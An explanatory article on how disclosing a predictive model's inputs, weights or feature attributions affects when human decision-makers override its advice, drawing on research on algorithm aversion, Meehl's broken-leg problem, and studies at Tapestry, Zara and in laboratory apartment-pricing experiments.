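# How Seeing a Model's Inputs Changes When People Override Its Advice

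## What people can be shown about a model, and how reliance is measured

A predictive model uses facts about a new case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay or how many coats a shop will sell. Usually a computer has fitted the model to past cases. In many workplaces the model only gives advice, which the person making the decision can override. Psychologists have compared such models with expert judgement since the middle of the twentieth century, and the models have usually been more accurate. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites a classic literature in which even the simplest linear models are more accurate than individual experts. Someone who overrides a model's advice is therefore likely to be less accurate on average, though not in every case.

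A model's inputs, also called features, are the facts it uses to produce its output. People who can see the inputs tend to build their own explanation, or narrative, of how those facts led to the recommendation, and may then overrule the model because of it. Sometimes they catch a real error this way, but they can also reject good advice because their narrative is wrong. To find out which happens more often, a researcher has to specify what people saw and what counts as relying on the model too much or too little.

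### Four kinds of disclosure

Designers and regulators use the word "transparency" for at least four different arrangements, and a single loan application is enough to show how they differ. An applicant asks a bank for €12,000 to repair a roof. The file records debt payments that take up 40% of the applicant's income, two missed payments in the past two years, four years in the current job and some savings. The bank's model puts the risk of default at 22%. (The numbers here are invented, and real credit models are more complicated.)

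In the simplest arrangement, the loan officer sees only the facts of the case and the model's 22% estimate, so she cannot tell which facts the model used. If she raises the estimate to 30% because of the missed payments, she may be counting them twice, since the model may already have taken them into account. If she lowers it because of the savings, she may be adding information the model lacked.

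Under input disclosure, the bank tells the officer which facts the model uses but not how it combines them. Here the model uses only the share of income that goes on debt, the number of missed payments and the years in the current job. The officer can therefore tell that it did not use the savings or the roof, but she does not know whether a missed payment adds one percentage point or ten.

Visible weights supply that. The bank shows her the rule itself:

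risk of default (%) = 4 + 0.3 × (debt payments as % of income) + 5 × (missed payments) − 1 × (years in current job)

For this applicant the sum is 4 + 12 + 10 − 4 = 22. The officer can check it by hand and work out that one missed payment instead of two would have lowered the risk to 17%. This is only practical with a simple rule, because nobody can read the weights of a model that has millions of them.

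A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered a model's output in one case, compared with a reference point that is often the average case. SHAP is a common method for producing one. Suppose the average applicant spends 30% of income on debt, has missed half a payment and has spent six years in the job, which gives a risk of 9.5%. The risk for the applicant being assessed is 12.5 points higher, and the attribution divides that difference among the inputs: missed payments +7.5, debt +3, years in the job +2. Time in a job lowers the risk under the formula, but this applicant's four years are listed as raising it because the average applicant has six. An officer who sees the list without the formula could conclude that the bank penalises people for staying with an employer.

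Anyone who has the weights and the averages can compute the attribution for a linear rule like this one. If the model is complex, the attribution may be all the officer can get, and it holds only for this applicant, since the same input may count differently for the next one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, distinguish models simple enough to read from explanations added to a complex model afterwards, some of which work by fitting a simple approximation around a single case.

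Their own experiments show how to separate the effects of the arrangements. Participants predicted the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model, and all of them saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For some, the model used only two of those facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and for others it used all eight. Only some participants saw the coefficients. The rounded predictions were identical throughout, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the way the researchers presented the model. If a study adds the case facts, the list of inputs and the weights all at once, researchers cannot tell which of them made the difference.

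### Overriding, ignoring and relying too much

People override a recommendation when they consider it and decide otherwise, and ignore it when they decide without considering it. In both cases, the bank's records will usually show only that the model recommended refusal and the officer approved.

Counting how often people agree with a model is not a good way to measure reliance. Suppose the model recommends approving 60 applications out of 100. One officer checks every recommendation against the file and disagrees with 48 of them. A colleague never sees the recommendations and approves 60 applications for reasons unrelated to the model's. By chance alone, the colleague will match the model about 52 times, on 36 approvals and 16 refusals. Both officers then have an agreement rate of about 52%, although only the first considered the advice. In practice the colleague would probably match the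 model more often, since missed payments make both people and models less likely to approve an application. Even a high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that people are using the advice.

Other evidence can distinguish the two officers. The software may log whether somebody opened the score, or the bank may ask for written reasons at the time of the decision. An experiment gives stronger evidence. If a researcher changes the recommendation but not the file, and the decisions stay the same across many files, the advice has no influence on them.

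None of this shows whether an override was a good idea. People over-rely on their own judgement when they give it more weight than is justified by its accuracy relative to the model's, so measuring over-reliance requires a benchmark that compares the two. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and an officer overrides it in 30. If she is right in 10 of those 30, her final decisions are right 70 times, and the bank would have done better using the model alone. If she is right in 18 of the 30, her override rate is still 30%, but her final decisions are right 86 times.

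Outcomes are also often hard to observe. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Logg and colleagues make the same point about choosing employees and dating partners, where choosing one person prevents you from seeing how the alternative would have turned out.

Over-reliance on advice is the opposite failing, in which a decision-maker follows the model when she could have known it was wrong. If a clerk has typed €4,500 for a monthly debt payment of €450, and the correct figure is in the file, an officer who accepts the resulting score has relied on it too much. But if she follows the model's advice and approves twenty applicants whose risk really is 5%, and one defaults, she has done nothing wrong, because she could not have known which one would default. The same officer can rely too much on the model and too much on her own judgment in one afternoon,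 by accepting the score based on the typing error and then overruling a sound score because of a hunch about roofs.

European law uses some of this vocabulary. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that assess credit. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, such a system must be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* adds that its overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and decide to "disregard, override or reverse" it. Neither article prescribes any one of the four kinds of disclosure or mentions over-reliance on one's own judgement. The duties, originally due on 2 August 2026, do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation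 has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as credit and employment. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

### Weight on advice

Where the decision is a number and not a yes or no, researchers have a finer measure than agreement. The participant makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a second estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has travelled:

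weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say the loan officer first puts the risk of default at 10%, then sees the model's estimate of 22%. If she settles on 16%, her weight on advice is (16 − 10) / (22 − 10) = 0.5. A final answer of 13% gives 0.25. The weight is 1 if she adopts the model's figure and 0 if she stays at 10%.

A weight of 0 can come from an officer who never looked at the model's figure, or from one who studied it, noticed that the model leaves out savings, judged that the savings offset the missed payments, and kept her 10%. Logg and colleagues describe a weight of 0 as ignoring advice, which fits the arithmetic, but in the terms set out above only the first officer ignored it. Similarly, a weight of 1 can come from someone who copied the number without thinking or from someone who checked every step and found nothing to correct.

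The measure has further limitations. An officer who reads the 22%, decides that the model is badly mistaken and lowers their estimate to 8% has a weight of about −0.17. Researchers commonly record weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1, as Logg and colleagues did, so a person who reacted strongly against the advice gets the same score as someone who never read it. When the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Averages can also mislead, since a group mean of 0.5 may come from everyone moving halfway or from half the group moving all the way and the other half not moving. Few workplaces record a first estimate, and writing one down may itself make people look harder at the case.

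The weight people give to advice can be compared with the weight that would have been best for accuracy. When the advice comes from one other person picked at random, the best weight is generally 0.5, which means moving halfway from one's own guess to the advice. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way. Logg and colleagues also tested advice for which the best weight was higher. They told some of 671 participants that the advice came from one person out of a pool of 314, and told others that it came from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of all 314. Individual errors largely cancel out in an average of that size, so participants with the algorithm should have adopted its advice completely, a weight of 1. They gave it a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the single person. Participants trusted the algorithm more than the person, but they fell further short of the best weight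 with the algorithm (by 0.66) than with the person (by 0.26).

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) used the name "algorithm aversion" for people becoming less willing to choose an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even over a human forecaster who does worse, while forgiving their own mistakes more readily. Other writers have cited the work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues object that in the same experiments, participants who had seen no track record either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. In their own research, participants who guessed how much a man weighed from a photograph gave identical advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. When a bonus depended on accuracy, 88% chose a statistical model's estimate over another participant's, and 66%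 chose it over their own. The weaker preference when the alternative was the participant's own estimate suggests that some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in oneself.

In one of these experiments, 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them for the government or its contractors, gave less weight to all advice than 301 members of the public did. When the advice came from an algorithm, the experts' forecasts were also less accurate than the public's. The experiment used only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and the sanctions came on 29 December, so discounting it was not a mistake. Across all three forecasts, though, the experts' confidence made them less accurate, as we would expect if they relied too much on their own judgement.

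Most of these participants knew almost nothing about how the algorithm worked, and they had not seen it fail. Algorithm aversion in the 2015 sense is a response to visible errors. People who see a model's inputs may object to a recommendation before any error is visible, because they believe the model failed to account for something.

### The broken leg

People sometimes have good reason to overrule a formula. The classic example comes from Paul Meehl, the American psychologist whose 1954 book compared statistical prediction with clinicians' judgement. Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a probability of 0.90 that a certain Professor X will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, the sociologist should disregard the equation.

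Meehl explains that the equation misses the broken leg because broken legs are rare. The sociologist built the equation on 500 cases and checked it on 250 more, and none of the 750 involved a broken leg, so the data offered no way to give it a weight. The sociologist can still use the fact with confidence, because a broken leg belongs to a class of injuries that everybody knows keep people from moving about, and going to the cinema requires moving about. This makes the fact close to decisive without any guess about this particular professor.

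Private information is a fact that helps predict the outcome and that the person has but the model does not use. For the loan officer, an example would be a letter in the file announcing that the applicant's employer will close next month. The two missed payments are not private information, however alarming they look, because the formula already deducts ten points for them.

Those who reply to Meehl's example accept it, but argue that people think they have found a broken leg more often than they have. Suppose the sociologist overrides the equation on 100 evenings, each time predicting that the professor will stay at home. On ten of those evenings there is something as decisive as a fracture, and the override is right every time. On the other 90 there is only a cough, or a rumour that the professor is tired, and the professor goes to the cinema on 81 of them, as the equation predicts. The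 sociologist is therefore right on 19 evenings out of 100, while the equation would have been right on 81. Overriding the equation only in the ten real cases would have raised its 81 correct predictions to 91.

The uniqueness of a case is not by itself a reason to overrule the formula in that case and not in others, because every case is unique, including the 81 evenings on which the professor goes out as usual. The urge to override reflects an older objection, which the psychologist Gordon Allport made in 1942. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes in his own life determine whether he will. Meehl had some sympathy with this, but somebody who does not know all those causes still has to make a forecast.

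Seeing a model's inputs could help or hurt an officer's decisions about when to override it. If she knows that the model uses missed payments but not savings, she can check whether the fact that troubles her is already in the formula. She needs to know this, among other things, before she calls the fact a broken leg. But the list can also prompt her to find an omission in every file, since any short list of inputs leaves out nearly everything about a person.

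### The illusion of explanatory depth

People's ability to tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one depends partly on how well they judge their own understanding, and some evidence suggests they judge it badly. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then tried to answer a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation,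 and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after people tried to explain. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals, so the illusion is not just general boastfulness. Other researchers later found it in children and in experts.

The cause of the illusion is less settled. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Anyone who can use a zipper will feel that they know how it works, and ordinary English uses the same words for both kinds of knowledge. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People may therefore lower their rating of how well they understand a zipper because trying to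 explain anything makes them more modest in general, and not only because they have found a gap in what they know about zippers.

The zipper findings do not prove that loan officers misjudge their grasp of a credit score, but the two cases are similar enough to take seriously. An officer who has learned that the model uses debt, missed payments and years in the job knows its inputs and output, and she uses the score every day. People mistake that sort of familiarity for knowledge of a mechanism. Unless she has seen the weights, she could not write down the steps from the three facts to 22%, and she may not realize this until somebody asks her to try. If she then rejects the 22% because she is wrongly sure that the model has made too much of the missed payments, she is making an error that researchers call overconfident troubleshooting: rejecting a recommendation because one believes, wrongly,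 that one understands the process behind it well enough to correct it.

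## Stock allocators at a fashion company who could follow the model's reasoning

The term "overconfident troubleshooting" comes from a study of Tapestry, the New York company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Tapestry's stock allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop that gets too few runs out (a stockout) and loses sales, while one that gets too many is left with stock that another shop might have sold. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, compared allocators' decisions when they had advice from a model whose reasoning they could follow and from one whose reasoning they could not. The allocators accepted more advice from the model they could not follow and did better with it, although earlier research had suggested that people would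 trust a model more if they could see how it reached its answer.

### Two models for the same job

In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown reports that for half of the decisions, allocators received a recommendation from a weighted moving average, which multiplied each of the previous three weeks' sales by a fixed weight and added up the results. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with other information, such as promotions and holidays. This model was hard to interpret because it relied on patterns a computer had found in past data, not on a rule an analyst had written in advance. Its greater complexity made it harder still.

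An allocator using the average was in roughly the same position as a loan officer who has the bank's formula, so the study was closer to a test of showing people a model's weights than of showing them only a list of its inputs. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' own first judgement, so the allocators did not accept the opaque model's advice simply because it agreed with them.

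DeStefano and colleagues found the difference in acceptance under "high perceived uncertainty", when allocators felt unsure what would sell. Brown reports that when the two models performed about equally well, overruling the average led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. She does not report the size of these losses.

The models performed about equally well, so the difference in sales has to come from what the allocators did with the recommendations. If the machine-learning model had been much better, higher sales would have been unsurprising and would not have been evidence about how people use advice.

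The allocators may have reasoned just as well when they overrode the average as when they overrode the opaque model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each model left alone gets the quantity right in 70 decisions out of 100, and that an allocator who overrides either one is right half the time. She overrides the opaque model 10 times and the average 40 times, in cases no harder than the rest. With the opaque model she is right 68 times, 63 by following it and 5 by overriding it. With the average she is right 62 times, 42 by following it and 20 by overriding it. Her overrides are equally accurate in both conditions, but she does worse with the average, the model she understands, because she overrides it more often.

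MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* uses the Tapestry result as an example of algorithm aversion, which it defines as any "conscious or unconscious reluctance" to accept algorithmic recommendations. This definition is broader than the 2015 one.

### From a surprising number to an override

After the experiment, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees to understand its results. Ten were decision-makers, two were managers and two had developed the algorithms. The allocators said that when a recommendation surprised them, they looked for the reason behind it. They could find one for the average's recommendations because its rules were explicit. They then built a narrative connecting the inputs to the output, and in doing so often found something to correct. Brown quotes the researchers' explanation that allocators overruled the average "because they believed they understood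 the causes, effects, and inner workings".

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A shop sold 4 of a certain handbag three weeks ago, 6 the week after that, and 2 last week. The company's rule gives the latest week a weight of 0.5, the week before it 0.3 and the earliest week 0.2:

recommended shipment = (0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × 4) = 3.6

That means shipping 4 bags. The allocator expected about 6, so she checks the inputs and sees that last week's sales of 2 carry half of the total weight. She remembers that it snowed last week and reasons that the rule counted the drop in sales as a fall in demand, when customers had only stayed at home because of the weather. She therefore ships 6 bags instead of 4.

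She is right that the rule used the 2, gave that week the most weight, and didn't account for snow. But she doesn't know that snow caused the 2, or how many bags the shop would have sold in better weather. According to DeStefano and colleagues, troubleshooters overestimate their understanding of "complex processes". The complex process here is the shop's trade, because nobody fully understands why a handbag sells one week and not the next, while anyone can learn how a three-week average works in a minute. The illusion of explanatory depth makes it easy to overestimate, because a person who has just followed every step of a calculation feels that she understands what the calculation is about.

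If the machine-learning model had recommended the same 4, the allocator could still have remembered the snow, but she could not have seen how much weight the model gave last week's sales or whether the promotions and holidays in the data had already raised the figure. She would have doubted the recommendation but had no obvious way to correct it. Some allocators would ship 6 anyway, but they could not point to the number that was wrong.

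### When the snow story would be right

The snow may be what Meehl called a "broken leg", a fact the model lacks that is important enough to justify overriding it, or it may be too minor to matter. Whether it justifies shipping 6 depends on several facts that the allocator could try to find out.

One is how many sales the shop lost to the snow. If it would have sold 4 bags in normal weather, replacing the 2 with 4 raises the rule's answer to 4.6, and she should ship 5. If it would have sold 6, the answer is 5.6, which rounds to 6. So by shipping 6, she assumes that last week would have been about as good as the best of the three without the snow. She could also distrust the snowy week enough to leave it out. The remaining weights are 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives (1.8 + 0.8) / 0.5 = 5.2, which means 5 bags. Even if she is right to throw out last week's figure, then, 6 is one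 bag too many. She can tell from the snow that the rule's answer should go up, but not by how much, so she can easily correct it by the wrong amount.

Next week's weather matters too. If the snow is still on the ground, last week's sales are the best guide to next week's, and the low figure deserves the weight the model gives it. If the snow has gone and the customers who stayed at home come in a week late, 6 may be too few.

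She can also check whether the snow contributed to the weak sales. If every product in the shop sold badly last week, and so did the same handbag in other shops in the city, snow is a plausible explanation. If the shop's other bags sold as usual, the problem is with this bag. She may find a better explanation in the stock record. If the shop had only 2 bags left, it could not have sold more than 2, however many customers asked for one. She would then have a very good reason to override a rule that averages sales, because it would underestimate demand.

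She focused on the 2 because it pulled the recommendation away from what she expected. She did not ask why the shop had sold 6 the week before. If the company ran a promotion that week, then the 6 is the unusual figure, the shop normally sells between 2 and 4, and the recommendation of 4 is already generous. People who examine a calculation only when they dislike its result will tend to find the errors whose correction favours their own view.

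A colleague might look at the same three numbers, decide that the bag is going out of fashion, and ship 2. She would be counting the latest week's poor sales twice, because they had already lowered the rule's figure from 5.2 to 3.6.

Sales figures make it easier for allocators to notice when an override sent too many bags than when it sent too few. An allocator who ships 6 and sells 4 has two bags left over and may reconsider her reasoning about the snow. A colleague who ships 2 and sells both sees what looks like a perfect result, and she won't hear about the customers who were turned away unless the shop reports them. Sending too many can also cause a stockout elsewhere, because when stock is limited the extra bags have to come from another shop. So the stockouts at Tapestry do not show that allocators generally preferred to ship less than the average recommended.

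In two field experiments on retail pricing, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues also found that human interventions can reduce a firm's profits, but that some are much better than others. The interventions did the most harm when a prediction made beforehand had marked them as likely to do badly. This suggests a company could sort overrides before acting on them, instead of accepting or forbidding them all. For the handbag, it could ask the allocator how the shop's other products sold in the same week.

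### What else differed between the models

The Tapestry experiment does not establish that companies should hide the workings of their models, because the two models differed in more than visibility. The simple model used three weeks of sales, while the complex one used sixteen, along with promotions and holidays. Allocators also knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. Any of these differences could have affected how often they accepted the advice.

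The difference in data alone would lead even a sensible allocator to override the three-week average more often than the machine-learning model. Suppose she knows a promotion starts on Monday. The average doesn't account for it, so she should raise the shipment. The machine-learning model already uses promotions, so raising its figure for the same reason could count the promotion twice.

Judging by the results, most of the extra overrides were probably not well-founded corrections. Such corrections should have improved on the average's recommendations. Since the average was about as good as the machine-learning model, the allocators using it should then have done better than those using the machine-learning model, but they did worse. This argument assumes that the two models were about equally good at the decisions in question. It also shows only that overrides of the average did worse, in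 total, than overrides of the machine-learning model, not that they did worse than following the average would have.

The average may also have produced more surprising recommendations. In the invented rule above, a fall in the latest week's sales from 6 to 2 lowers the recommendation by two bags. In a plain average of sixteen weeks, the same fall would lower it by a quarter of a bag. Tapestry's machine-learning model was not a plain average, but a model that uses a longer history can react less to one odd week. Allocators looked for an explanation when a recommendation surprised them, so a model whose recommendations change sharply might be overridden more often than a steadier one, even if nobody could see how either worked.

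A cleaner experiment would give every allocator the same recommendations from the same model, but only half would see how the model reached its figures. Within each half, the company would tell some allocators that respected colleagues had tested the model and not mention the testing to the rest. It could then measure the effect of seeing the model's reasoning separately from the effect of hearing that colleagues had tested it. Laboratory experiments have held the model fixed in this way, but their participants were not professional stock allocators.

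The interviews partly address what the design leaves open. Allocators described looking into the average's reasoning and finding grounds to overrule it, which fits better with visibility mattering than with their merely wanting a model with more data. But these are the accounts of ten decision-makers at one company, and people asked to explain a decision may give a tidier reason than the one they had at the time. The interviews also can't establish that the troubleshooting was overconfident, because an allocator who correctly blames the snow would probably describe her troubleshooting in the same words as one who blames it wrongly.

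The paper has not changed since. Katherine Kellogg's MIT publication list, which includes work from July 2026, still gives it as an October 2022 working paper, and Tim DeStefano's page at Georgetown University lists only the version on SSRN, a repository for research papers. Later work on other decisions has found something similar. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had people make a series of business decisions with uncertain results. Making the AI interpretable did not reliably lead people to use it more, and sometimes they used it less. The researchers note that under uncertainty, the best available choice can look like a mistake afterwards. For example, an allocator might follow a sound recommendation of four bags, see six customers ask for one, and come up with a new story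 about what the rule gets wrong.

### Colleagues who had tested the model

According to DeStefano and colleagues, the allocators accepted the machine-learning model because they could not question it and because they knew that people like themselves had worked on it. The researchers call the second reason "social proofing the algorithm", meaning including respected peers in its development and testing. They do not claim that people simply prefer what they cannot understand.

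The name comes from "social proof", the tendency of people who are unsure what to do to follow others, assuming that the others know more. An allocator who is unsure how many bags a shop will sell, and who can't examine the recommendation, knows that colleagues with the same experience as hers helped to build the model and tried it out. This reduces her uncertainty, so she accepts the figure. With the average, she can settle her doubts by examining the rule, and doing so often gives her a reason to disagree.

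Relying on colleagues is reasonable up to a point. If a model regularly sent winter coats to Miami in July, an experienced allocator would probably notice while testing it, so her approval is some evidence that the model is good in general, but much weaker evidence about any one shipment. If someone enters last week's sales in the handbag example as 20 instead of 2, the three-week rule recommends 12.6 bags, and an allocator who looks at the inputs will see the 20 and correct it. If the same error goes into an opaque model, an allocator who trusts the model because her colleagues tested it could well ship the surplus. She would be relying on the advice too much if she could have checked the correct figure. The higher sales at Tapestry show that accepting the opaque model's advice was beneficial overall in the decisions studied, but not that allocators could tell its good recommendations from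 its bad ones.

People can also be less likely to follow a model, however good it is, when they know their colleagues ignore it. *Algorithm Aversion*, a large field study on a ridesharing platform, looked at why drivers disregarded an algorithm designed to help them choose better locations. The two important factors were herding, the tendency to do as other drivers do, and the drivers' own experience of the context.

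It would be worth testing whether social proofing works for a model whose reasoning people can follow. A company could ask respected allocators to help choose the weights of a three-week average, then try it for a season. If the other allocators accepted it as readily as the machine-learning model, the opacity at Tapestry would have mattered less than the colleagues' involvement. The authors expect that the combination of the two mattered, in which case many allocators would still find reasons to overrule the average even though their colleagues had helped design it.

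### Zara's markdown tool

At the fashion retailer Zara, managers overrode good recommendations for a different reason. For *Believing in Analytics*, Felipe Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven clearance sales there, using records from a tool that recommended how far to cut prices but let managers set their own. According to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, managers who followed the tool in a pilot test increased their clearance revenue by almost 6%, and Zara introduced it worldwide. Managers then began to deviate from the recommendations, sometimes more than half the time. They cut prices when the tool recommended no change, or cut them further than it recommended. Revenue was lower for managers who deviated more often.

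The managers' goal differed from the tool's. Zara sent them weekly reports on how much stock remained, and they were used to selling off nearly all of it as soon as possible. The tool was designed to maximize total revenue by the end of the sale, which could mean cutting prices more cautiously at the start.

Suppose a shop has 100 coats and two weeks to sell them (the figures are again invented). If the manager cuts the price to €50 at once, all 100 sell in the first week and bring in €5,000. If she follows the tool's advice and charges €80, she sells 50 coats in the first week for €4,000. In the second week she cuts the price to €40 and sells 40 more for €1,600. She ends with €5,600 and ten unsold coats. But at the end of the first week she still has 50 coats, and a manager who judges herself by that number will think the tool has failed.

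She could fully understand how the tool calculated €80 and still overrule it because she disagrees with its goal. The job of Tapestry's allocators, by contrast, was to maximise sales, which was also the models' purpose. Whether people share a tool's goal affects the remedy. Hiding the calculation from Zara's managers, for example, would have done nothing about the stock reports.

Some of the deviations may have involved little thought. Most managers were more likely to depart from the tool when they had too many price recommendations to check, although they understood that it was meant to simplify their work. A manager with hundreds of recommendations may use the old rule of thumb without considering the new figure, which would be ignoring the advice rather than overriding it. Zara's managers were not alone in deviating from their tool. IESE Insight mentions earlier research at a consumer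 electronics company whose managers overrode theirs more than 80% of the time.

Zara changed its dashboards to show managers the revenue they had earned and to make that feedback easier to interpret. Managers then followed the tool's recommendations more often, and the paper highlights the effect on "those who used to override the tool the most". These managers had the most room to reduce their overrides, and some would probably have done so without the new feedback, because groups picked for extreme behaviour tend to become less extreme. The change still fits the paper's diagnosis, because it showed revenue, which the tool was trying to raise, to managers who had been watching a different measure.

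Allocators at Tapestry could see how a recommendation was made, and they used that information to dispute it. Zara's new feedback was a form of transparency about results. It showed managers what their prices had earned, which is harder to dispute. But a manager who learns that she took €5,000 still doesn't know that she could have taken €5,600. IESE Insight recommends comparing decisions across seasons so managers can see how the new approach performs against the old one. Altintas and colleagues made the comparison more direct by showing people the AI's earnings next to their own, and trust in the AI went up.

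## Laboratory users shown how a model computes its answer

The allocators at Tapestry worked with two different models, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of seeing how one of them reached its answer. In laboratory experiments on apartment prices, spare parts, product demand and bicycle rentals, researchers have given everyone the same advice and varied only what people learned about the method behind it. Most participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to take part online, so these experiments are better evidence about first reactions to a model than about the habits of people who use one every day.

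### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

The four apartment-price experiments, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in full in 2021, had 3,800 participants in all. The predictions stayed the same while the researchers varied the number of inputs (two or eight) and whether participants could see the coefficients. The two-input model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

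For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, the two-input model predicts $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000. The eight-input model kept the same constant and the same weights for bathrooms and square footage, and added terms for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

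For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They divided the participants at random into five groups, four with a version of the model and one without. Everyone practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each estimate, and then estimated the prices of twelve new ones without feedback. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

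The researchers used these answers in three ways. The gap between a person's guess and the model's output measures how well she can predict the model. The gap between her own estimate and the model's output measures how far she deviates from it. For the first ten apartments, which were ordinary, a small deviation was usually best because the model was more accurate than the participants. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms and the model overpriced them badly, so there a large deviation was a sign that somebody had caught the error. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

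| Group | People | Error in guessing the model's output | Deviation from the model | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
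| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the coefficients of the two-input model cut people's average error in predicting its output by 36%. Seeing them didn't help with the eight-input model, and the people who saw all eight were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model. Participants received a flat fee of $2.50, which gave them little incentive to multiply and add eight numbers in their heads.

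Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it. The researchers had expected participants with the visible two-input model to stay closer to its predictions than participants with the hidden eight-input model, but found no significant difference. People with the visible two-input model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

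In the first experiment, everyone who saw coefficients, taken together, ended up about $12,000 further from the model's prediction than everyone who did not, a small but statistically significant difference. In the third, which measured how much weight people gave the model's advice, those who saw coefficients gave it slightly more. Because these differences point in opposite directions, they are poor evidence that visible coefficients generally make people more or less willing to override a model.

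All four groups with a model relied too much on their own judgement. Someone who copied the model's rounded predictions would have missed the real prices of the ten ordinary apartments by about $165,000 on average, while participants missed them by $232,000 to $248,000. They still did much better than people without a model, who missed by $331,000, but they gave up much of the possible benefit by adjusting the predictions, whether or not they could see how the model worked.

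### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The formula overpriced the two unusual apartments because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million. It had no sale price, but a third bathroom in such a small apartment is plainly not worth another $350,000.

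People with the two-input model knew the number of bedrooms, which the model did not use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compare this to Meehl's broken leg. The eight-input model used the number of bedrooms but made nearly the same mistake, because it priced bedrooms and bathrooms separately and could not represent how the value of a bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms. A participant who checked only whether the model used the number of bedrooms would have wrongly concluded that it had accounted for the single bedroom.

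The researchers thought visible coefficients would help people catch these errors, because the formula shows that the model adds as much for a third bathroom as for a first. Instead, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated figure for the three-bathroom apartment. The difference was small, about $37,000 or a fifth of a standard deviation. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. In the second experiment, 750 new participants did the same task with prices divided by ten, to resemble those in the rest of the United States, and the difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

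In both experiments, people who saw the coefficients made larger errors about the real price of the two-bathroom apartment than people who did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction. People who had no model were more accurate than either group. The model had improved participants' estimates of ordinary apartments but worsened their estimates of this unusual one. This was over-reliance on advice, since the number of bedrooms was on the screen.

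The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients. They saw that the formula added a lot to the price for extra bathrooms, and they designed an apartment to expose this. So visible weights can help someone who is looking for a model's weak points and has time to think about them. The participants were instead pricing one apartment after another.

### Why the coefficients got in the way

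Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed errors to information overload, in which people shown too many numbers overlook something important about the case. For example, someone multiplying square feet by $1,000 may not notice that the apartment has three bathrooms but only one bedroom.

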